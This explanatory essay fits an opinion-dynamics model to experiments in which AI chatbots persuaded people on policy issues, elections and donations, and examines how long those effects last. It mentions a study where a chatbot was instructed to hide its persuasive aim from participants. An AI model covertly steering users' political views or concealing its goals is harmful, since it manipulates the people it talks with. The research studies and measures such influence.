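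People may not have a single opinion that governs both what they say and what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased stated support for a real petition and raised the share of people who signed it by more than 10 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across models and types of conversation. Conversations that focused on information about the issue had relatively large effects on attitudes, without the same advantage for behaviour. So a chatbot that produces a large shift on a 0–100 scale is not necessarily the one that gets people to act, and an equilibrium calculated from survey answers describes what people would say in the long run, not necessarily what they would do.

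A conversation can also have a strong effect on behaviour. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, people who talked with an AI fundraiser gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

### Whether the shift grows with the gap

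If people in the model move a fifth of the way toward a persuader at 100, those who start at 20 move 16 points, those who start at 50 move 10, and those who start at 90 move 2. The obvious alternative is that everyone moves by the same amount, say 12 points, unless they reach the end of the scale first. People who already agree move less under both rules, so observing this is not enough to confirm the model.

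The 2025 results fit proportionality fairly well. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, 1.6 times the overall average. If their average starting position was 25, a proportional rule implies an average starting position of 54 for all participants, which is plausible. The alternative fits less well. If half the participants disagreed, the other half must have moved only 3.6 points on average, which a ceiling could explain only if most of them started within a few points of 100.

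In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders depended on the starting attitude in a similar way, falling from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement to 3.7 at the 75th. A proportional rule gives this ratio if the two percentiles are at about 30 and 70. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who already agreed had less room to change. This explanation is hard to separate from the proportional rule when the persuader is at the end of the scale, because the listener's room to change then equals the gap between their positions.

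In the model, a chatbot at 100 moves a voter at position s up by a fraction of 100−s, and a chatbot at 0 moves them down by the same fraction of s. The difference between the two outcomes is that fraction of 100, wherever the voter starts. The election experiments offer another check, because Lin and colleagues tested whether this difference varied with the voter's initial preference. They found no clear variation in Canada or Poland. In the United States, the difference was 0.8 points larger for each standard deviation of initial preference toward Trump, which is small in absolute terms but more than a quarter of the average effect.

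This check can't rule out that everyone moves by the same amount, because two equal and opposite shifts also produce a constant difference. But the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that the US effects were strongest when the AI supported a candidate the participant initially opposed. Both a proportional rule and a ceiling effect would produce this pattern.

People with extreme views don't fit either rule as neatly. Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and analysed strong opponents, strong supporters and everyone else separately. Among the 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure ended up 22.7 points apart from those who talked to one against it. When a chatbot argues for the opposite end of the scale, people near either end should therefore move by almost 23 points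 under a proportional rule, or about 11 under a rule of equal shifts.

The 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 24, which fits both. But the 209 strong supporters moved only 5.6 points, with an interval from 2 to 9. Ceilings can't explain the small shift, because the supporters had almost the whole scale to move along.

The model is consistent with this if strong supporters are more stubborn than other people or give the chatbot less weight. Each person's shift could still be proportional to their gap, even though people with larger gaps don't always move further. To test that directly, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's position instead of the listener's, for example by having it argue for a moderate version of a policy with some participants and a radical version with others.

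### Answers meant to please the researchers

Participants may guess that the researchers hope to see a change, and adjust their answers to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A control group that chats about something else doesn't solve the problem, because its members have no reason to think anyone wants them to change their minds.

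If some of the measured shift is only politeness, every long-run estimate based on it is too high. For example, if 3 of David's 12 points are politeness, his estimated equilibrium shift falls from 17.1 to 12.9 points.

The best evidence against a simple demand effect comes from an experiment that told some participants what the chatbot was trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively strong effects. Agreement rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label that identified the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

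People who knew the goal argued back more and moved half as far as those who didn't, whereas people who wanted to please the researchers should have moved further once they knew it. Eagerness to please is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, some people may have resisted on purpose after learning that a campaign had tried to hide its intentions from them, so the experiment also shows that answers depend on what people believe about the situation as well as on the arguments.

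In the model, the disclosure halves (1−θ)p, but the equilibrium shift depends on whether p or 1−θ falls. If David's p falls from 0.4 to 0.2 because he listens less, his first-step shift drops from 12 points to 6 and his equilibrium shift from 17.1 to 10. If his θ instead rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because he holds his old view more firmly, his first-step shift also drops to 6, but his equilibrium shift drops to 7.1.

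Other replies to the objection are less direct. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 participants found a chatbot designed to influence their moral judgements no more convincing than a control chatbot. It infers that they were unaware of the influence. But a sample that small could easily miss a difference, and people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it convincing.

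The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more informative. The 2026 experiments didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, and everyone answered the same questions, so participants' wish to be helpful should have raised answers in both groups by about the same amount. That wish could explain part of the AI's 13.9 points, but it could hardly explain the AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that politeness can't easily explain effects still detectable months later.

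*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment with several versions of a political conversation. It argues that participants may have guessed the topic was polarisation, but to produce the results deliberately they would have had to guess which version the researchers expected to work best. The paper acknowledges that demand effects are still possible, and treats the immediate results as upper bounds on durable change. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they are upper bounds for a single conversation, but generally not if the persuader keeps talking.

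## How stubbornness is estimated, and what the estimates show

If constant exposure first shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, a person with a stubbornness (θ) of 0.8 can't move more than 12.5 points in total, while one with a stubbornness of 0.2 might move up to 50. A forecast therefore needs a value for θ. Most estimates come from small groups of people discussing a problem, and some recent ones come from simulated groups of language models.

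### Which measurements reveal θ

For one person and one persuader, three numbers are enough: the gap, the first-step shift and the equilibrium shift. The first-step shift divided by the gap is (1−θ)p. The first-step shift divided by the equilibrium shift is θ + (1−θ)p. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ = (first-step shift / equilibrium shift) − (first-step shift / gap)

David moves 12 points at the first step, which is 0.2 of the 60-point gap and about 0.7 of the 17.1 points he moves in total. His θ is therefore 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

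The two measurements of David's opinion should be far apart in time. If a researcher takes the second one right after the second step and it is one point too high or too low, the estimate of θ is 0.42 or 0.58. The same error in a measurement at equilibrium gives 0.46 or 0.54. But two late measurements can't determine θ, because David has stopped moving by then. They show only that he crossed 29% of the gap, and someone with a θ of 0.05 could have crossed the same share much more slowly.

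In a group, stubbornness can be estimated without the early measurement if we know who listens to whom, and how much. In *Group dynamics on multidimensional object threat appraisals*, Friedkin, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021) rearrange the equilibrium equation to solve for 1−θ. It equals a person's total change of opinion divided by the distance from their initial opinion to the average of everyone's final opinions, weighted by how much that person listens to each member.

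Anna, from the two-person example, starts at 20 and ends at 33.3, while Ben ends at 60. She gives a quarter of her listening weight to herself and the rest to Ben, so her weighted average of their final opinions is 53.3. She has moved 13.3 of the 33.3 points from her starting opinion to that average, so 1−θ is 0.4 and θ is 0.6, the correct value. A researcher who wrongly believed that Anna splits her weight evenly would estimate θ as 0.5, and one who believed that she listens only to Ben would estimate it as 0.67.

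In a small discussion, researchers can ask people who influenced them. Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues point out in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) that this doesn't work for large groups or online networks, where researchers have to infer influence from data. That is hard because influence can pass through intermediaries, and because people choose friends who already resemble them, which looks like influence in the data.

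There is also usually too little data. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) write in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* that existing methods often need a long series of opinions or snapshots from several separate discussions, whereas real datasets typically contain a few answers per person, often just "for" or "against". Their method assumes that the network is roughly known and checks whether a given range of stubbornness values and initial opinions could have produced a series of yes/no answers. It can rule values out, but a match only means that they are possible.

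Yes/no answers discard a lot of information. Clara, David, Elena and Felix all start at 40 and reach 52 after one step. If a survey asks whether they are above 50, all four answer "no" at the start and "yes" at every later step, although their eventual shifts range from 12.6 to 60 points.

*Social Influence Network Theory* reports a field study of school-board politics in which Friedkin used the model to work back from people's observed preferences to their initial ones. He surveyed 267 people in five policy groups about how their district should divide money between schools, and estimated the influence network from their discussion, advice and friendship ties. He then calculated which initial preferences would have led to the observed ones. This worked only for the most influential members, because the others' initial views had no detectable effect on the outcome. The estimates ranged from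 −267 to +45, with the sign showing which policy a person favoured. This wide range probably means that the calculation magnifies small errors. Friedkin also derived each person's stubbornness from the network, so the study can't show whether those stubbornness values were accurate.

### What people in small groups reported

According to Friedkin and Bullo, as cited by Ristache and colleagues, the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only opinion model that has gone through a consistent series of experiments with people. *Assessing the Model* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 2011) evaluated it on groups of two, three and four. The largest dataset with detailed results comes from *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) and covers 120 undergraduates at a university on the US West Coast, in 30 groups of four.

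Each group discussed 15 dilemmas in random order. One, quoted by Ravazzi and colleagues, is whether to put an inheritance into safe, low-return investments or risky, high-return ones. Participants first wrote down privately how confident they would have to be, from 0 to 100%, to take the risk. They then talked until their opinions settled, which took a median of 11 minutes, and gave a final answer. Finally, each person divided 100 units between themselves and the other three according to how much each had influenced their opinion.

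The number of units people kept for themselves determined their stubbornness, θ. For someone who kept 64 units, θ was 0.64, and 64% of the remaining weight went to their current opinion. Their next opinion was then 64% anchor, 23% current opinion and 13% other people's opinions. The researchers didn't adjust any of these numbers to improve the fit.

The average self-weight was 0.64. The standard deviation was about 0.3, judging from the average of self-weight times one minus self-weight, which Friedkin and colleagues also report. This is a wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1, and it includes differences between one person's answers on different issues. Some people kept all 100 units, and this became more common over the 15 discussions.

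A forecast based only on average stubbornness would be misleading. Suppose a persuader has a weight p of 0.4 and the gap is 60 points. Someone of average stubbornness (θ = 0.64) eventually moves 11 points. Someone one standard deviation less stubborn (θ = 0.34) moves 26.2 points, and someone one standard deviation more stubborn (θ = 0.95) moves 1.2. The last two shifts average 13.7 points, a quarter more than the first.

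The model predicted final opinions well, with a correlation of 0.87 between predicted and observed values. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because people whose opinions start high on the scale tend to end high. The correlation for changes of opinion, which is more informative, was 0.81, so the predictions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far people moved and in which direction.

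However, participants divided the units after the discussion, when they already knew whether they had changed their minds. Someone who hadn't could reasonably conclude that they had relied mostly on their own opinion. The self-weights may therefore partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict.

### Signs that the reported values are too high

Friedkin and colleagues also predicted final opinions from the model's prediction and the person's initial opinion together. If the model had given the initial opinion the right weight, the coefficient on initial opinion should have been about zero. It was −0.28, meaning that people ended up less attached to their initial opinions than their self-weights implied.

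The frequency of agreement supports the same conclusion. About 63% of the 450 discussions ended with all four people giving the same answer. In those discussions, any weighted average of the final opinions equals that answer, whatever the listening weights are. Everyone who changed their answer therefore moved all the way to the average, so the 2021 formula gives them a θ of exactly zero.

In half of these cases the group settled on a compromise that had been nobody's initial opinion, so all four members had moved and should have had a θ of zero. The reported self-weights can't have followed this pattern, because their average would then have been about 0.6 at most, even if everyone in the other discussions had been completely stubborn.

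The self-weights still contain some information. In the model, if all four members start with different opinions, they can agree on one member's initial opinion only if that member is completely stubborn and the others are completely open. The estimated probability of this kind of agreement was 69% in groups where everyone reported being either completely open or completely closed, and 9% at the opposite extreme.

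Participants may have agreed on a number to complete the task. Half the experiment's conditions put little pressure on groups to agree, but those groups seem to have treated agreement as necessary anyway. A participant who accepted the common number might still have privately leaned toward their old view, which couldn't be detected from their final answer. If so, the formula underestimates stubbornness, and the self-weights may be closer to the truth.

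People's stubbornness also changed from one discussion to another. Those who had been more influential in earlier discussions gave themselves more weight in later ones, and this effect grew. A person whose average share of influence had been 10 percentage points higher kept about 5 more units of weight for themselves in the second discussion and about 17 more in the last.

The 2021 experiments by Friedkin and colleagues avoid one of these problems by treating stubbornness and the weight on one's current opinion as separate quantities. Groups rated images of nine animals and two countries, Russia and North Korea, as good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. A person's stubbornness can differ across these three ratings. For example, someone might refuse to reconsider whether North Korea is bad but readily change their mind about how strong it is.

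The model predicts that final ratings stay within the range of the group's initial ratings, and that each person moves toward a weighted average of those initial ratings without overshooting it. Participants rarely violated these constraints. This supports the idea that people average opinions, but it doesn't help estimate θ, because the constraints hold for any θ between 0 and 1.

### Why the weight people give to advice is not 1−θ

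Experiments on advice seem to offer an easier way to estimate stubbornness. A person estimates some quantity, sees another estimate and may then revise their own. Psychologists divide the revision by the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice, and call the result the weight of advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 52 after seeing 100 has a weight of 0.2. People usually move less than halfway to the advice. Researchers can label the same advice as coming from a human or an AI to test whether the stated source changes this weight.

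In the model, the weight of advice after a single revision is (1−θ)p, which equals 1−θ only if people put no weight on their current opinion. David's stubbornness θ is 0.5, but his weight of advice is 0.2 after one revision, or 0.29 if he keeps revising until his opinion settles. Estimating his stubbornness as one minus the weight of advice would give 0.8 or 0.71, both too high.

Comparisons between human and AI advice are as ambiguous as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment. If an AI label raised someone's weight of advice, they might be listening more closely or they might be less attached to their first estimate. Being less attached would have the larger long-run effect.

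A partial revision also need not reflect stubbornness. Someone who guesses the height of a building and then sees a better-informed guess may move a third of the way because both guesses contain some information. They have no particular reason to drift back later. The weight on their own estimate reflects how much they trust it, whereas θ describes a pull that continues after the opinion has moved. An advice experiment would have to repeat the advice or ask again later to detect that pull.

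### Language models have a different anchor

Simulated discussions provide long series of opinions, which are hard to collect from people. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 language-model agents exchange posts about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent received an initial stance between −1 (complete disagreement) and +1 (complete agreement). The researchers converted the posts into numerical opinions and tested which of eight models best predicted new discussions.

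The Friedkin-Johnsen model did almost no better than DeGroot's, so adding attachment to the initial stance helped little. By contrast, adding a pull on all agents toward the same opinion, which Probine and colleagues call bias, reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The table gives the range of fitted weights across the three topics, in a version where agents can also be influenced more by those who agree with them.

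| Language model | Initial stance | Shared bias | Own current opinion | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.17–0.37 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.00 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.05–0.17 |

The weight on the initial stance is tiny, even though the prompt repeated that stance before every post. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights imply that an agent starting at −1 ends at about 0.64 and one starting at +1 ends at about 0.87, so the assigned gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.23.

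The shared bias is mathematically also an anchor, because it is a fixed opinion with a fixed weight. Anyone who assumed that the anchor was the initial opinion would conclude that these agents have almost no stubbornness, even though they keep returning to a different opinion. The same mistake is possible with people. If someone is surveyed just after a news story has changed their opinion, their first answer isn't the opinion they will return to.

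*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) compared 50 Llama 3.2 agents with a Friedkin-Johnsen simulation. Opinions ran from −2 to +2. Ten agents always stayed at +2, and the other 40 started between −1 and +1. After ten rounds, those 40 had moved toward +2 by 1.49 to 1.92 points among the Llama agents, depending on the topic, compared with 0.47 points in the Friedkin-Johnsen simulation.

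Berjawi and colleagues assumed a θ of 0.5 instead of estimating it, so this result doesn't show that the model is wrong for such agents. With θ = 0 and equal weight on all other agents, the same equation gives a shift of 1.8 points after ten rounds. The language models also moved 0.66 to 0.78 points toward agreement on three of the four topics when no agent had a fixed opinion, which a shared bias would explain.

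None of these values measures human stubbornness. An agent's initial stance is a phrase in a prompt, without the memories, friends or habits that might draw a person back to an old view. The opinion it returns to probably comes largely from its training, although Probine and colleagues note that the prompts and the method of scoring posts may contribute. Berjawi and colleagues told agents to move by at most one category per round, which affects how fast opinions change. Probine and colleagues warn against using language models as substitutes for people without separate validation. The fits are more useful for predicting what happens when chatbots talk to one another.

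### From dilemmas to political views

The students' average stubbornness of 0.64 may not apply to persuasion by chatbots. If it did, a first shift of 10 points could never grow beyond 15.6. A single measurement is enough to estimate θ only with an added assumption, such as the rule that stubbornness equals the weight on one's current opinion. In the one-person model, this rule makes p equal to 1−θ, so a 12-point shift across a 60-point gap gives θ = 0.55 and an eventual shift of 15.9 points. Without the rule, the same 12-point shift could be either Clara's or Felix's.

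Unlike most political views, the students' opinions were also only minutes old and concerned hypothetical choices, and the students probably had little to lose by changing them. Someone who has voted for the same party for twenty years may be much more stubborn. But the students had to defend their answers in front of three other people, while a chatbot user can give in without anyone noticing. A group member can also win the others over, whereas a chatbot with a fixed position never moves toward the user's. These differences would not all change θ in the same direction, so we can't tell from them whether 0.64 is too high or too low.

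Persuasion experiments give an upper limit on average stubbornness. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the most persuasive setup moved initially opposed participants by about 26 points on average. The gap between a participant and the persuader can be at most 100 points, and a persuader can close at most 1−θ of it. If the anchors stayed fixed and the answers were sincere, these participants' average stubbornness was therefore at most 0.74. If their gaps also averaged 75 points and were unrelated to their stubbornness, it was at most 0.65. The students' average is just compatible with this limit, but so is any lower value, including zero.

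How quickly a shift in opinion fades depends on the length of a step as well as on θ. The students' discussions settled within minutes, so several steps must fit into that time. If each step took one minute and θ were 0.64, less than 1% of a shift would remain after five minutes without further discussion. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the effect of a chatbot conversation remained after a month. With a fixed anchor, a θ of 0.64 could produce that result only if a step lasted about a month, and nothing about an 11-minute discussion suggests steps that long.

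## What remains after a single conversation

Once the persuader falls silent, an opinion in the model moves back toward the anchor. With p at zero, the equation for the shift y loses its push, and only the surviving part of the earlier shift is left:

y(t+1) = (1−θ)y(t)

Each silent step removes a share θ of the remaining shift, so after k silent steps the shift is (1−θ)ᵏ times its size right after the conversation. David (θ = 0.5) is 12 points from his anchor after one step of exposure, and the next three silent steps reduce this to 6, 3 and 1.5. Clara (0.75) is down to 3 points after one silent step, while Elena (0.2) needs just over three to lose half of her shift. All three eventually return to 40, because the long-run shift is zero for any θ above zero. Felix stays at 52 because he has no anchor.

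Friends who haven't changed their minds speed up the return. Suppose someone gives a share q of their remaining weight to friends who stay at the person's old opinion. The shift is then multiplied by (1−θ)(1−q) at each step. With q = 0.3, David keeps 35% of his shift per step instead of 50%. Felix keeps 70% per step, so his shift now fades away too, even though he has no attachment to his old view.

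The model also predicts how effects fade. The gap and the persuader weight determine the size of the shift, but neither appears in (1−θ)ᵏ, so retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later survey, should be the same for strong and weak persuaders. It should also fall by the same factor every month. Follow-up surveys let us check both predictions.

### Political opinions weeks and months later

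In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month for participants' first conversation and 42% for their second.

Lin and colleagues recontacted American voters more than a month after the election conversations. Their main estimate tracks changes in each voter's preference. Voters who had moved by 10 points during the conversation were on average still 3.4 points from their original preference, a retention of 34%. This method is more sensitive than comparing whole groups, but it counts every change of opinion, whether or not the chatbot caused it. Someone who thought harder about the candidates during the conversation and kept the new view would also raise the estimate. Lin and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely to matter, because voters gave their first two answers only about eight minutes apart.

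The direct comparison between voters who had talked to opposing chatbots gives a retention of 26%, or about three quarters of a point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for vote choice show how noisy these comparisons are. The effect on intention to vote for Harris went from 3.1 to 3.0 percentage points, while the effect on intention to vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing.

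In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their comparison of AI with human experts, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, so 5% remained, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

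This could mean that the AI's effects last longer, but the evidence for that is weak. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, about 1 point would have remained, well within their confidence interval of −1.1 to 1.9. The results are compatible with the model's prediction that retention doesn't depend on the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the AI's effects faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it. The AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions changed without much thought tend to be less durable.

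The effect on donations did not last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI fundraiser nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from almost 15 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Some smaller experiments found no fading over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI increased people's intellectual humility, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. But the confidence interval for the change included a loss of about half the effect.

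*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports that its effects grew. An index of how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 right after the conversations to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index also rose for the neutral conversations, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two kinds of conversation only increased from 0.107 to 0.128. Only 47 people completed the follow-up.

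### How long other kinds of persuasion last

Persuasion from other sources also fades. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 experiments in which people read or watched something political, answered questions immediately and answered them again about ten days later. Most repeated other researchers' studies. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained.

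Results varied widely between experiments. People who saw research on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of their shift. Those who learned what economists thought about various policies kept 15%, and the effect of wording a gun-control question in terms of safety or rights disappeared. Coppock grouped the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last, based mostly on how much new information the material contained. On average, 58% of the effect remained in the group with the most new information, and 18% remained in the group that mainly reminded people of things they already knew or cared about.

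A single stubbornness value for everyone can't produce these differences, because retention in the model depends on the listener, not the message. The model could account for them if people are more stubborn about some issues than others, or if new information moves the anchor as well as the current opinion. The model fits better with Coppock's finding of essentially no relationship between the size of an immediate effect and the share that remained, which we would expect if everyone's shift shrinks in proportion.

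The effects of campaign advertising fade faster. In the 2000 US presidential campaign, a television ad lost half its effect in about four days, although some of it lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the immediate effects were larger but faded faster and more completely.

By these standards, the effects of chatbots are not unusually durable or short-lived. The table puts the political results in order of delay.

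| What people saw or heard | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Television ads, 2000 presidential campaign | 4 days | about 50% |
| 18 survey experiments | 10 days | 44% |
| Newspaper op-eds (one of the 18) | 10 days | 52% |
| The same op-eds | 30 days | 50% |
| GPT-4o on UK issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on the US election | over 1 month | 26–34% |
| Newer AI models on UK issues | 5–10 months | 14% |
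| Human persuaders on UK issues | 5–10 months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

### Why a single rate of decay doesn't fit

If θ is constant, an effect that halves in ten days should halve again in the next ten. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) provides the cleanest test of this, because the same people answered the same questions at three different times. In the experiment, 3,567 workers from an online job marketplace read either one of five real opinion pieces or nothing. The pieces moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

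After ten days, 52% of the effect remained, and after thirty days, 50%. Had it kept shrinking at the initial rate, only 14% would have remained by then. The remaining effect shrank by about 6.3% per day over the first ten days but only 0.2% per day over the next twenty, which Coppock calls a "hockey stick" pattern. Memory of earlier answers is unlikely to explain this, because half of the participants read another op-ed at the ten-day survey as a distraction, and this made little difference.

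The AI results support the same conclusion over a longer period. If conversations kept 39% of their effect each month, the middle of the range for GPT-4o, less than 0.01% (0.39¹⁰) would remain after ten months. The 12.9-point effect in the 2026 experiments would shrink to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 points remained.

The people in the experiment with professional canvassers answered again after about five months, not ten. Even if everyone had waited only five months, the predicted effect would be 0.12 points, below the confidence interval's lower end of 0.4. If everything that remained after one month had been permanent, the later effect would have been about 5 points, above the interval's upper end of 3.3. The decay seems to continue after the first month but slow down over several months.

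This comparison is less reliable than the one for op-eds because it combines two different experiments. The 2026 experiments used a mix of mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told all of them to rely on information. They covered only the ten issues that the debaters chose. Many participants had several conversations, sometimes about the same issue in more than one experiment, which could have refreshed the effect. The researchers also had not registered the follow-up in advance.

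If conversations in the 2026 experiments kept 82% of their effect each month instead of 39%, a constant rate of decay would leave 14% after ten months, and no slowdown would be needed. The share that remains can differ between samples even when the message is the same. When Coppock tested arguments about free trade, 12% of the effect remained in a nationally representative sample and 49% among online marketplace workers, although both estimates are imprecise. The AI experiments alone therefore don't rule out a constant rate. The op-ed experiment does, at least if everyone is equally stubborn, and it makes slowing decay the more likely explanation for the AI results too.

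The decay could slow for several reasons. The simplest is that part of the shift lasts, for instance because the anchor has moved. Coppock suggests that people give a new argument too much weight while it is fresh, then settle on a lower weight but keep the argument in mind.

Differences between people can produce the same curve even if every anchor is fixed. Suppose half of a group are like Clara and half are like Felix. Right after one step of exposure, the average shift is 12 points. It falls to 7.5 after one silent step and 6.4 after two, then stays close to 6. The Claras have gone back to their old opinion and the Felixes have kept all of their shift, but the group average can't distinguish this from everyone keeping half. For such a mix to explain the 2026 results, though, some people would have to go for most of a year with almost no pull toward their old view.

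A third possibility is that part of the immediate effect was politeness toward the researchers, which would probably be gone by a later survey. If politeness accounted for 3 of the AI's 12.9 points, the genuine effect would have fallen from 9.9 to 1.9 points, so 19% of it would have remained instead of 14%. This would help explain a fast initial drop, but not why some of the effect remains months later.

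### People who don't come back

A follow-up survey can only measure the people who answer it. In the op-ed experiment, 84% of participants returned after ten days and 69% after thirty. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up in September 2026, about 69% returned (2,782 of 4,055 people, excluding the donation experiment).

Dropout can make groups less comparable if people leave one group more often than another. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested whether AI dialogues could correct common misconceptions. Within ten days, about 6% of the people in each of its two dialogue groups had dropped out, compared with less than 1% of those who had read a textbook passage. In the op-ed experiment, however, reading an op-ed had no clear effect on whether people returned. In the 2026 follow-up, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

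Even with equal dropout, people who return may differ from those who don't. They may be more interested in politics, for example, or have liked the conversation more. If people who found the chatbot irritating went back to their old opinions and ignored the invitation, the measured retention would be too high.

A cautious way to handle missing participants is to assume that they have all returned completely to their old opinions. Lin and colleagues did so for the 16% of voters who didn't come back, and their main estimate of retention fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would reduce the AI's remaining effect in the 2026 follow-up from 1.9 points to about 1.3, or 10% of the immediate effect.

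But the decay doesn't fit a constant rate even after allowing for dropout. Under the same assumption, op-eds kept about 44% of their effect after ten days and 34% after thirty. A constant rate that left 44% after ten days would leave less than 9% after thirty.

### Why corrected beliefs may last longer

The most durable result comes from an experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against both for about eight minutes. In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated.

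Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points in either direction. At least 86% of the effect therefore remained, whereas 15% would have remained if people had retained 39% of it each month. When Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of people who didn't return had gone back to their old belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

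*Science* issued an expression of concern about the article in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article and the published analysis used different rules to screen participants, and a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. In the accompanying abstract, they still report that the effect remained after two months.

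The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. So the errors are unlikely to explain the effect, although some of the figures above may change.

Changes to beliefs about facts may last longer because these beliefs can rest on a few pieces of evidence. Two or three pieces of supposed evidence might convince someone that a government staged an attack. If a chatbot shows that this evidence is false, the person no longer has their old reasons when they next think about the subject. In the model, this would mean that the anchor has moved. An opinion about taxes or immigration also depends on values, party loyalty and personal experience, which a nine-minute conversation mostly doesn't change.

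People also encounter opposing arguments at different rates. A voter who has changed their mind about immigration will probably hear the other side again within days, from the news or from friends, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not hear it defended for months. The model represents less frequent opposition as a weaker pull from friends or, if the anchor stands for a constant outside influence, as a lower θ.

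Neither explanation fits all the results. In Coppock's capital-punishment experiment, 93% of the shift in opinion remained after ten days, so changes in policy opinions don't always fade quickly. New information isn't enough to make a change last either, since the AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments made dozens of factual claims per conversation and most of their effect still disappeared. Their claims supported a position that the researchers had assigned, while GPT-4 Turbo addressed the reasons each person had given for their own belief. This difference may affect how long a change lasts more than how large it is at first.

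The difference in timing may also make the conspiracy results look more exceptional than they are. Costello and colleagues stopped tracking beliefs after two months, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up began after about five months, so the corrected beliefs could have faded after the Costello study ended.

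## What repeated exposure adds

People who use a chatbot regularly may go days or weeks between conversations, and in that time their opinions can return toward the anchor. How far their opinions move in the long run depends on how much of one conversation's effect is left when the next one begins.

### Peaks and troughs

Suppose each conversation closes a share c of the distance that remains between the person's opinion and the persuader's position. A share m of the person's total shift then survives until the next conversation. If z(n) is the shift right after conversation n, the person starts the next conversation at m × z(n), and the distance left to close is G − m × z(n). The next peak is therefore

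z(n+1) = m z(n) + c(G − m z(n)) = cG + (1−c)m z(n)

This has the same form as the equation for constant exposure. The first shift is cG, and adding up the series gives the level at which the peaks settle:

peak = cG / (1 − (1−c)m)

The troughs, just before each conversation, settle at m times the peak.

If the first conversation shifts a person by 12 points across a gap of 60, c is 0.2. If the conversations are a month apart, m is about 0.39, the middle of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The person's shift rises to 12 after the first conversation and falls to 4.7 before the second. It then rises to 15.7, falls to 6.1 and rises to 16.9, and soon alternates between 17.4 and 6.8.

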